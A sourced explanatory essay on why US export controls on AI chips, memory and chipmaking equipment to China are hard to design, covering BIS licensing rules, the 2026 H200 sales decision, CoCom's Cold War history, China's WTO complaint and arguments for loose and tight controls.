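# Why export controls on dual-use AI components are hard to design

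## What is controlled and how an export control works

An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item to certain places, users or uses without a government licence. Such rules cover weapons and dual-use items, which are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Nearly all components of artificial intelligence (AI) are dual-use, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of many of them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. American officials worry about sales to Chinese companies as well as to the armed forces, because goods sold to a company may end up with the army under China's policy of military-civil fusion, which directs civilian firms, universities and technology to serve the military as well.

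The H200, a data-centre processor, is an example of a dual-use component. It comes from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. A chain of shops can use H200s to forecast how many coats each branch will sell next week. A laboratory can use them to predict the shapes of proteins. An army can use them to train a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage and passes their positions to a targeting system. The chip does all of this by multiplying large tables of numbers at great speed, and its circuits are the same for every customer. An inspector can therefore not tell from an H200 what the buyer plans to do with it, whereas a missile seeker has one plausible use, which is clear from its design.

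The H200 is used in data centres to train AI models. It draws hundreds of watts and would rarely go near a battlefield. A drone or missile carries a much smaller and cheaper chip, which only has to run the trained model and may be no different from the one in a phone or a car. A control on the data-centre chip does not restrict the smaller one.

### The components in order of production

The H200 stands near the start of a chain that runs from factory machinery to published papers.

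| Component | How common it is | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Few and very costly at the advanced end | ASML of the Netherlands alone sells the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light; American and Japanese firms make most other advanced tools |
| AI chips | Millions sold each year, to businesses of every kind | Nvidia and its American rival AMD design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them; Huawei designs the best-known Chinese alternative, the Ascend |
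| Memory | Ordinary memory is in every phone; high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data, is scarce | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States; ChangXin leads China's efforts to make the high-bandwidth kind |
| Servers | Standard equipment in any data centre | Many assemblers, chiefly Taiwanese and American |
| Rented computing | Open to almost anyone with an account | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators in many countries |
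| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Closed weights stay on their developers' servers; anyone can download open ones | A few American companies for the strongest closed models; Chinese and American companies for open ones |
| Published research | Free to any reader | Universities and companies all over the world, many of them Chinese |

The number of suppliers increases down the table, and the last two rows contain no physical goods. Controls have therefore concentrated on the upper rows, where a government may find a chokepoint, which is a step in the supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), some experts regard high-bandwidth memory as a key chokepoint for China's production of advanced chips, including the Ascend.

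The same study shows that American controls left much of the chain open. In September 2025 Chinese firms could still buy older generations of chip technology, many materials and some advanced chips under licence. They could also rent computing from third parties, use open-source technology, take part in research and have foreign companies train their staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not seriously address rented computing until November 2026, when it issued a rule on remote access. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

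### How American law controls them

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the powers the act confers. BIS may regulate exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It may keep a list of controlled items and require licences for them. It may also issue rules without the advance notice and comment period required of most American agencies. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department cited that power for its November 2026 rule.

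The Commerce Control List contains the controlled items, and each entry has a code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, and 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. A chip falls under the entry if its technical performance exceeds a set threshold. Whether a listed item needs a licence also depends on its destination. For AI chips, the most important destinations are the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.

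An item that requires a licence can still be exported if the government approves. The exporter applies, and BIS and other agencies review the application under a published policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless there is a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they decide each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve, which for most firms is close to a ban.

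The H200 shows how much turns on the review policy. In January 2026 BIS moved it and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China, while the licence requirement stayed where it was. The exporter now has to certify, among other things, that:

- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States;
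- sales to China will not delay American orders;
- the sale does not breach the rules on military users and uses;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave.

Licence applications to ship H200s to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when they don't expect to be refused. By that reasoning, a presumption of denial stops trade partly by discouraging firms from applying, so the number of refused licences would understate its effect.

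Other controls, known as end-user and end-use controls, depend on who will receive an item or what it will be used for, regardless of its performance. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign firms and other bodies that BIS considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them listed dual-use items and, in many cases, unlisted ones. A separate Military End-User List similarly restricts exports to firms tied to foreign armed forces. The first Trump administration relied mostly on such lists, above all against Huawei, whereas the Biden administration added controls on exports of entire classes of technology to China as a whole.

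A list of restricted parties covers only the parties it names. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended the lists to any company at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended the rule within two months, during trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS also expects companies to look into warning signs, but many end-use rules apply only if a company has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use. The Congressional Research Service observes that this standard limits firms' liability for what happens to their goods.

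The Act also lets BIS privately inform a single company by letter that a particular activity needs a licence because it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes these "is informed" letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often followed by public rules. In June 2026 BIS put one to a new use, restricting two AI models.

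Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and South Korea, so American export controls would achieve little if they covered only goods made in America. Two doctrines extend them to foreign-made goods. The first covers a product when controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The second, the foreign direct product rule, covers certain goods made with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain nothing from the United States. BIS widened this rule in 2020 to cover chips that any firm in the world made for Huawei with American tools. In 2024 it extended the rule to more chips and chipmaking equipment, which affected South Korean companies operating in China.

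In a June 2026 case, the rule applied to sensors and automotive software that two subsidiaries of Bosch, the engineering company, produced in Germany. Bosch needed American licences for these products because the plants relied on chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers derived from American technology, and because Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. BIS imposed a civil penalty of about $36 million and remarked that Bosch's small American export-control team had lacked the expertise to deal with the new rule, according to *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a survey by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The rule thus puts much of the compliance work on foreign companies, which have to know where the technology in their factory equipment came from.

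Instead of applying its export rules to companies abroad, a government can persuade allies to adopt similar controls. The United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands so that their controls on chipmaking tools would match its own, though differences in rules and licensing remain.

### Feasible and effective

Each of these instruments must be both feasible and effective. A control is feasible if officials can recognise the item, track it and deny it to the rival at a bearable cost. It is effective if denying the item weakens the rival's forces.

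The feasibility of a control depends on whether officials can administer it and how much harm and expense it causes. Officials must be able to tell a controlled chip from an ordinary one and know where it goes after the first sale. The control can also lead to lost exports, friction with allies, retaliation and spending on enforcement staff. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS requested an additional $215 million for fiscal year 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. The effectiveness of a control depends on what the other side's forces need and what they can use instead. A control is less effective when there is foreign availability, meaning that a restricted country can get a comparable item from a source the control does not reach.

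An export control must be enforceable and must block something the target needs, but a design can pass one of these tests and fail the other. BIS could conceivably stop every shipment of Nvidia's newest chip to China, since one company designs it and most of the buyers are large. But if the Chinese army trains its vehicle-spotting program on older chips that it already owns, or on Huawei's, its drones will fly as before. A ban on every chip able to run the trained program would hurt if it held, because the drones need such chips, but it could not be enforced. These chips go into phones, cameras and cars and pass through countless distributors, and a serious attempt to stop them would halt much of the world's trade in electronics.

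Choosing what to control is difficult because the tests measure different things. An item is easy to control when few firms make it and few buy it, but its loss matters only if the rival's forces depend on it and have no substitute. Some items may meet both conditions. People who want tight controls and people who want loose ones disagree mainly about whether the most advanced AI chips do.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 met opposition over its cost before anyone could observe its effect. It was meant to close the route to China through third countries by requiring licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The rule exempted eighteen close partners of the United States, limited the total computing power that most other countries could import, and applied a presumption of denial to China, Russia and North Korea. Industry and allied governments protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim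 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. A new administration had taken office in between, so the protests may not be the whole explanation.

Washington's aims go beyond the test of effectiveness. According to the Congressional Research Service, they include keeping the American lead in chips and AI and slowing China's progress towards a self-sufficient chip industry. A control that held back a Chinese online retailer might serve those aims without depriving the Chinese army of anything. Security is not always the motive, either. Miller & Chevalier see a growing use of export controls as a tool of foreign policy in 2025 and early 2026, and a rule that a government keeps as leverage in negotiations may remain in force regardless of the evidence about its military effect.

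### Timeline

The Congressional Research Service covers the steps up to May 2025.

- **October 2022:** BIS required licences to send China certain advanced chips and the equipment for making them.
- **October 2023:** BIS revised its thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them.
- **December 2024:** BIS added high-bandwidth memory, extended the foreign direct product rule and put 140 more Chinese entities on the Entity List.
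- **15 January 2025:** BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and stopped enforcing it.
- **15 January 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security moved exports of H200-class chips to China to case-by-case review.
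- **31 May 2026:** BIS confirmed that chips for Chinese-headquartered firms need a licence anywhere in the world, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).
- **12 June 2026:** BIS restricted foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic; it withdrew the order on 30 June, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) records.
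- **19 November 2026:** A rule on data centres that serve Chinese firms took effect and removed most of the diffusion rule from the books, Morrison Foerster report.
- **3 December 2026:** The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of bills to tighten chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).
- **8 December 2026:** A senior House Republican released a defence bill with three chip measures, on which the House had yet to vote, as Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported.

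## The case for loose controls: common goods and continued sales

Advocates of looser controls on AI components make two arguments. The first is that controls cannot work, because the goods a government can stop at a border matter little to a rival's military, while the software and know-how that do matter cross borders anyway. The second is that selling chips serves American security better than refusing to sell them, because Chinese developers who can buy good American chips, though not the best, will keep depending on them and help pay for American research.

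*Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper on the futility of hardware controls, calls chip controls "leaky proxies" because Washington wants to limit the military use of AI software but restricts hardware instead. Chinese companies then buy chips that fall just below the performance threshold. When Washington restricts those too, the companies move to the next chip down. Each round brings the controls closer to hardware so common that nobody could enforce restrictions on it.

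### How CoCom worked

Most of the evidence for this view comes from the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom's history for the controls on China.

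CoCom's members, seventeen countries by 1989, were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They never signed a treaty because several governments did not want to publicize that they discriminated against Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris and agreed on lists of technologies to withhold from the Warsaw Pact and, through a related body called ChinCom, from China. The lists covered computers, telecommunications, metalworking machinery and power equipment, and each decision applied to all members at once. A government could ask for an exception to sell a listed item if it could show that the item was no longer militarily important or would probably not go to military use.

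A much looser body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, followed in 1996. It has 42 participants, including Russia but not China. They keep a common list, but each government decides for itself what to license.

### Why the list grew

The Biden administration promised a "small yard" of controlled technologies with a "high fence" around it. CoCom's members had wanted much the same, and the system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when they kept to a narrow list of militarily significant goods. Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons why the list did not stay narrow.

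Because civilian industry supported the Soviet armed forces, officials began to worry about the ability to make goods as well as the goods themselves. The 1976 Bucy Report, which shaped Pentagon policy, defined technology as the know-how needed to design and manufacture a product. The Pentagon then listed fifteen broad areas of critical know-how. But civilian and military factories use the same know-how, so the distinction between civilian and military technology became less clear. The report even favoured controls on computers in ordinary commercial use, arguing that they improved the "cultural preparedness" of the Soviets to exploit advanced technology.

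Carter and Reagan also used the controls to punish Soviet conduct, restricting exports over the trial of a dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Companies complained that they could not plan because the government kept imposing and lifting restrictions.

Domestic politics also encouraged strict controls. When trucks from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment, turned up in the Soviet units that invaded Afghanistan, members of Congress made a scandal of the equipment sale, which officials had considered harmless. Officials became more cautious as a result. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on keeping controls on personal computers, although *The Economist* pointed out that anybody could buy one "at a thousand different places".

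The controls on China have grown in a similar way. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno about fighting every day to limit what the controls covered, against pressure from the Pentagon and other agencies. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and by August it had allowed sales again, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on minerals. Some additions close a gap that sellers have found, so growth alone does not prove that a control has failed. But every addition brings more licence applications to judge and gives allies another reason to drop out.

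### Spies, exceptions and Soviet factories

The Soviet Union got much of what CoCom tried to withhold. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s it had about a thousand agents doing this worldwide. John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, said in 1982 that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had was acquired through Soviet intelligence services.

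CoCom's members weakened the system themselves. During the détente of the 1970s, they granted thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance. In the best-known violation, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make submarine propellers so quiet that NATO could no longer track the submarines. Toshiba had turned the Soviets down until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French government defended those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well" anyway.

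Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union was "thwarted less by CoCom than by itself". Soviet managers had to meet quotas, and adopting a new process put that at risk. At one chemical plant, they made British suppliers rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Chinese firms, by contrast, compete on world markets and have absorbed foreign technology well enough to dominate the trade in solar cells and lithium batteries. When they lost access to Nvidia's best chips, they linked larger numbers of weaker ones. One expert estimated that 3,000 or more of the permitted chips could do the work of 1,000 restricted ones, but would be more expensive and use more electricity.

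### Quarrels among allies

CoCom operated under easier conditions than American officials face today. Its members belonged to military alliances against the country they were restricting, and trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most a tenth of their total trade. They still quarrelled over how far the restrictions should go. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to ignore the embargo and honour their contracts, and the sanctions left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

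China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and neither Germany nor the Netherlands sees it as a direct military threat. No common body makes decisions for all the allies, so Washington negotiates with one government at a time. Chinese firms stocked up on chipmaking machines between the American announcement of controls and the allied ones. Some experts have called for a new CoCom, but Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides, and some might refuse to join.

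They advise keeping the list of controls short enough for allies to go on enforcing it, rather than ending the controls. This is a more modest claim than saying that nothing worth controlling can be controlled.

### Did CoCom delay the Soviet Union?

Defenders of export controls can reply that CoCom delayed Soviet progress, and some evidence supports this. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years, but he headed the Pentagon's export control programme and so was judging his own work.

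Using the Farewell documents, which an engineer in Directorate T passed to the West, the Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno rightly cite this as a failure of enforcement, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the Soviets could not use what they obtained. If stolen technology halved the gap, access to technology mattered, and stricter enforcement would have preserved more of the lead. The likely explanation is that the Soviet armed forces had first choice of the best engineers and equipment, and so absorbed foreign technology better than the chemical plants did.

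Nobody has managed to separate the effect of the CoCom embargo from that of central planning. The embargo did not stop the Soviet Union from remaining a dangerous military rival for four decades. The evidence suggests that it delayed Soviet electronics by a few years at most, and whether a similar delay would be worth having against China depends on how fast the technology moves.

The comparison is also weak because the two goods are needed in very different quantities. A shipyard needs only a few milling machines to shape better propellers, so a single illegal sale can do lasting damage. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, so smugglers have to succeed many times, although chips are much easier to hide than milling machines.

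### Chips as a fading chokepoint

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London research institute Chatham House, argues that the Cold War logic no longer fits the technology. Computing power once depended almost entirely on the hardware. Now developers also gain from more efficient algorithms, better model designs and cheaper ways of running a finished model. The comment cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used better memory management and synthetic data to build a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals. It adds that growing demand for AI makes smuggling more profitable. It also argues that how much countries benefit from AI will depend on how widely they use it, and that smaller models on ordinary chips are often enough for this.

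These points show that chips are not all that matters, but chips may still matter a great deal. Chatham House grants that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources. DeepSeek has said that a lack of computing power has made it hard to improve its models, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from a Washington institute that favours tight controls. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are barred from export to China. If so, the controls leak badly, but the companies evading them evidently think the best chips are worth the trouble.

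Chatham House proposes adding further layers of control. Governments would limit the computing power available for training, restrict who may put which queries to a powerful model, and verify the customers of cloud companies. A rival would find it harder to evade all three controls than to evade a ban on chips. The plan requires close cooperation among allies, but the institute complains that US policy keeps changing.

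### Beijing's legal case

The Chinese government considers the controls unlawful and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022, two months after the first chip rules. Jaffe (2026) describes its claims in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. China accuses the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological lead, restricting goods for civilian use, and compelling other countries to do the same. It notes that the American control list has about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements. It calls the measures a "disguised restriction on trade" that no national security exception can justify.

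The two central claims rest on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governs trade in goods. Article I requires a member to treat exports to one member the same as like exports to any other. Article XI forbids most restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes. On their face, the American controls seem to breach both. The United States replied that national security issues are "political matters not susceptible to review" by the WTO. China has expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but the dispute has not gone before a panel of judges. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending.

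If a panel did hear the case, the outcome would depend on Article XXI, the security exception. In 1949, the year CoCom began, Czechoslovakia challenged American export controls and lost by 17 votes to 1. The other members relied on the security exception without deciding whether the controls broke Article I. Recent panels have been less accommodating, and in December 2022 they rejected American claims of an "emergency in international relations" in disputes over metal tariffs and over labels for goods from Hong Kong. Jaffe therefore thinks the United States would do better to rely on a clause about trade in goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". No panel has yet ruled on the scope of that clause.

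A court, like an export officer, would thus have to judge how likely an ordinary commercial chip is to end up with the army. Jaffe believes that reports of the Chinese military acquiring commercial Nvidia chips help the American side, but he considers the dispute a close call. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) argues for a narrower reading of the exception, under which commercial and dual-use chips and models would not qualify. That reading would protect trade, but it would also rule out controls on nearly every component of military AI.

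### Selling to keep the customer

The argument for continued sales assumes that AI developers depend heavily on American chips. Developers write their programs to suit the chips they use, and many have built theirs around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving to Huawei's Ascend chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work, so few Chinese developers have reason to switch while Nvidia's chips are on sale. Huawei then gets fewer orders, and fewer outside programmers find and fix the faults in its software. A ban forces developers to switch, and they may never come back. Sales also fund Nvidia's research, and the United States can preserve its lead by keeping Nvidia's newest chips off the Chinese market.

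Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, similarly argued in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

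Nvidia has an obvious interest in the case for continued sales, but that does not make it wrong. The argument depends on two conditions, both of which the H200 tested: the chip must be good enough to beat Huawei's but not so good that Chinese developers catch up with American ones, and the Chinese government must let its companies buy it.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and said he had informed President Xi Jinping. AMD and other American chipmakers would get similar terms. The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, according to FDD. FDD opposed the sale, arguing that it would strengthen China's army and set a bad precedent. Federal prosecutors had just announced the arrest of two businessmen accused of smuggling H200s and other chips to China.

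In return, the United States would receive 25 percent of the revenue. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the payment took the form of an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips had to enter the United States for testing before they went on to China. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of such chips, with exemptions for those meant for American data centres, research and other domestic uses. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the tariff applies to chips passing through the United States on their way to any country, including allies.

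The BIS rule of January 2026 defines the eligible chips by technical limits. Besides the conditions described earlier, the law firm lists several that concern the buyer. The exporter must:

- give BIS a copy of the buyer's screening procedures;
- name any remote users in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, along with their owners;
- describe the physical security of the site where the chips will go;
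- verify, if the buyer sells AI services, that it will not secretly transfer model weights or give barred parties access to algorithms trained on the chips.

The exporter must also certify that production for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. The cap of half the American volume applies to total computing power, so a company cannot get around it by sending fewer, more powerful chips.

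### What China bought

Beijing was reluctant from the start to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips. In January 2026 Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing them, and officials summoned companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. By May Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July Chinese officials reportedly told some companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August.

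By early November, a large stock of H200s had built up in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before. The administration had also just moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

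Nvidia did not say how many chips the $2.4 billion represents, but prices allow a rough estimate. In late 2025 a server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan on China's unofficial market, or a little under $40,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 60,000 chips. The true number was probably higher, since the price includes the rest of the server, but ten approved buyers with 10,000 chips each would have only 100,000 in total. The table compares this with Chris McGuire's estimate of the cap in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a critique from the Council on Foreign Relations.

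| H200s for China | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders reported by January 2026 | About 2 million | McGuire |
| Maximum under the American cap | About 1 million | McGuire |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | Possibly under 200,000 | AsiaOne |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | Perhaps 60,000 to 100,000 | Estimate from $2.4 billion in sales |

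Beijing limited the trade far more than Washington did. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that China would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. The Chinese government seems to have accepted the argument that continued sales create dependence, and acted on it. Its July terms let companies use the H200 to train models, where Chinese chips were weakest, but reserved the job of running them for domestic suppliers' chips.

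Chinese companies, however, behaved much as Huang had predicted. By the end of October, the unofficial price of an H200 server had roughly tripled within a year. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion in total at list price. Chinese companies want American hardware, but Beijing can decide how much of it they can buy.

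### Is the rule coherent and enforceable?

Soon after the rule came out, before any chips had shipped, McGuire called it incoherent because it acknowledges that the exports pose serious security risks and then creates a way to permit them. He argued that the conditions would block most or all sales if officials applied them faithfully, and would provide no protection if they applied them loosely.

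He also thought that officials could not enforce it. High-bandwidth memory is so scarce that an exporter can hardly promise that chips for China won't delay American orders. The most likely buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which have documented ties to the Chinese military and security services. The Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. An exporter would have to certify that such firms will keep the Chinese military from using the chips, and the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that an exporter knew its certification was false.

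The cap did not reassure McGuire either. He estimated that a million H200s would add two and a half times as much AI computing power as China would otherwise install in 2026 from its own chips. If the US government later applied the same formula to Blackwell chips, the increase in 2027 could be more than tenfold. He concluded that the United States should sell China no AI chips at all.

The administration responds that controls should change with the technology, and that reviewing each sale lets officials allow the safe ones and refuse the rest. This answers the charge of incoherence fairly well. A government can consistently hold that a sale is risky but that its benefit justifies the risk, and governments routinely license dangerous goods on that basis. Case-by-case review also puts the burden of proof on the exporter, since BIS can reject an application it doubts without proving that anyone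 lied.

The answer is weaker on enforcement. Before the chips leave, an American laboratory can test them and BIS can study the buyer's papers. Once they are in a Chinese data centre, the main check on who uses them is the buyer's own screening. Congress set aside at least $10 million in the 2026 budget to enforce the limits on who may use advanced chips and for what, a small sum compared with $2.4 billion of sales in a single quarter. McGuire's worst case was avoided because few chips were sold, but that was mostly due to Beijing's policy, which it could reverse whenever its companies need more computing power. The ten firms that Washington approved after review also included Tencent, the kind of buyer McGuire had warned about.

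## The case for tight controls: scarce components or the whole country

McGuire wants the United States to sell no AI chips to China, and he considers chipmaking machines even more important. Supporters of such tight controls give two arguments. The narrow argument is that AI is common but a few of the inputs needed to make it are scarce, so a government should withhold only those. The broad argument is that anything sold to a Chinese company may reach the Chinese army, so controls must cover every buyer in the country.

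McGuire uses both a narrow argument, for limiting which goods are controlled, and a broad one, for applying the controls to more buyers. The two conflict over fairly ordinary goods, such as older chipmaking machines, which would stay on sale under the narrow argument.

### Flynn's list of components

Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sorted the components of AI into good and poor targets for controls more than two years before the first chip rules. He wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

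Flynn expected controls on general-purpose AI software to fail. Programmers build AI applications with free software libraries, which he compared to a machine shop for making specialised tools. Companies publish these libraries because outsiders improve them for free and new employees already know how to use them, so they will not spend money on preventing copies. Controls would also make American laboratories less attractive to the foreign researchers they rely on. Flynn expected controls to fail for untrained algorithms too, many of which are decades old, and for datasets without a military use.

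Flynn was more favorable to controls on software built for one purpose, such as surveillance. Such software is expensive to develop and its owners earn money by selling it, so they already guard against piracy. But he saw no need for new rules, because American law already covered data for training military systems and software specially designed for controlled goods.

This part of the analysis is outdated because Flynn assumed that a trained system could do only one narrow task. A single model can now write software, read images and translate. Some developers restrict access to such models and others give them away, so whether software is general or specific no longer indicates whether a government could control it.

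Flynn's ranking of hardware has held up better. He put chipmaking equipment first and advised against broad new controls on AI chips until Washington had restricted the equipment. A country that loses access to foreign chips but can still buy the equipment will make its own chips, and its designers will gain customers and experience. His example was the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. American controls kept Intel's processors out of it, so its builders used a Chinese design, and for two years it was the fastest computer in the world. Flynn added that the factory that made those processors may have used equipment imported under an American programme for trusted customers.

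Equipment is also easier to track than chips. In 2020 one firm made a few dozen of the most advanced lithography machines, at about $116 million each, and could not keep up with orders. The machines are enormous and their maker knows every customer, so they would be hard to smuggle.

The United States only partly followed the sequence Flynn recommended. It restricted equipment sales to two Chinese chipmakers, Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and SMIC in 2020, and in 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. But in October 2022 it restricted AI chips and a wide range of tools at the same time, and Japan and the Netherlands did not enforce matching rules until July and September 2023. For most of a year, Chinese firms could not buy the best American chips but could still buy many of the machines for making their own, the sequence Flynn had warned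 against.

### Who makes the machines

The figures behind the narrow argument come from *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) written testimony to a House subcommittee. Five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. American and allied firms hold the entire market for advanced lithography, etching and deposition tools.

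Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. In each one, a laser fires 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, which turn to plasma and give off the light that mirrors direct onto the silicon. The machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are a generation older but still print most layers of every modern chip. Only Dutch and Japanese companies make the DUV machines that advanced production requires, and China can still buy some of them.

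Chip production is concentrated too. TSMC leads Samsung in the most advanced processors, and three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory. That memory consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and South Korea has about half of the world's DRAM capacity. These positions depend partly on chipmaking tools, which account for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory. If China could build the tools, it could in time build the factories, and a ban on selling it finished chips would matter much less.

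No single country controls the chokepoint. ASML and Tokyo Electron need components that only American firms make, and ASML also depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. The United States can therefore interrupt the supply of chipmaking machines, but it can't replace what its allies sell.

### Why allies must join

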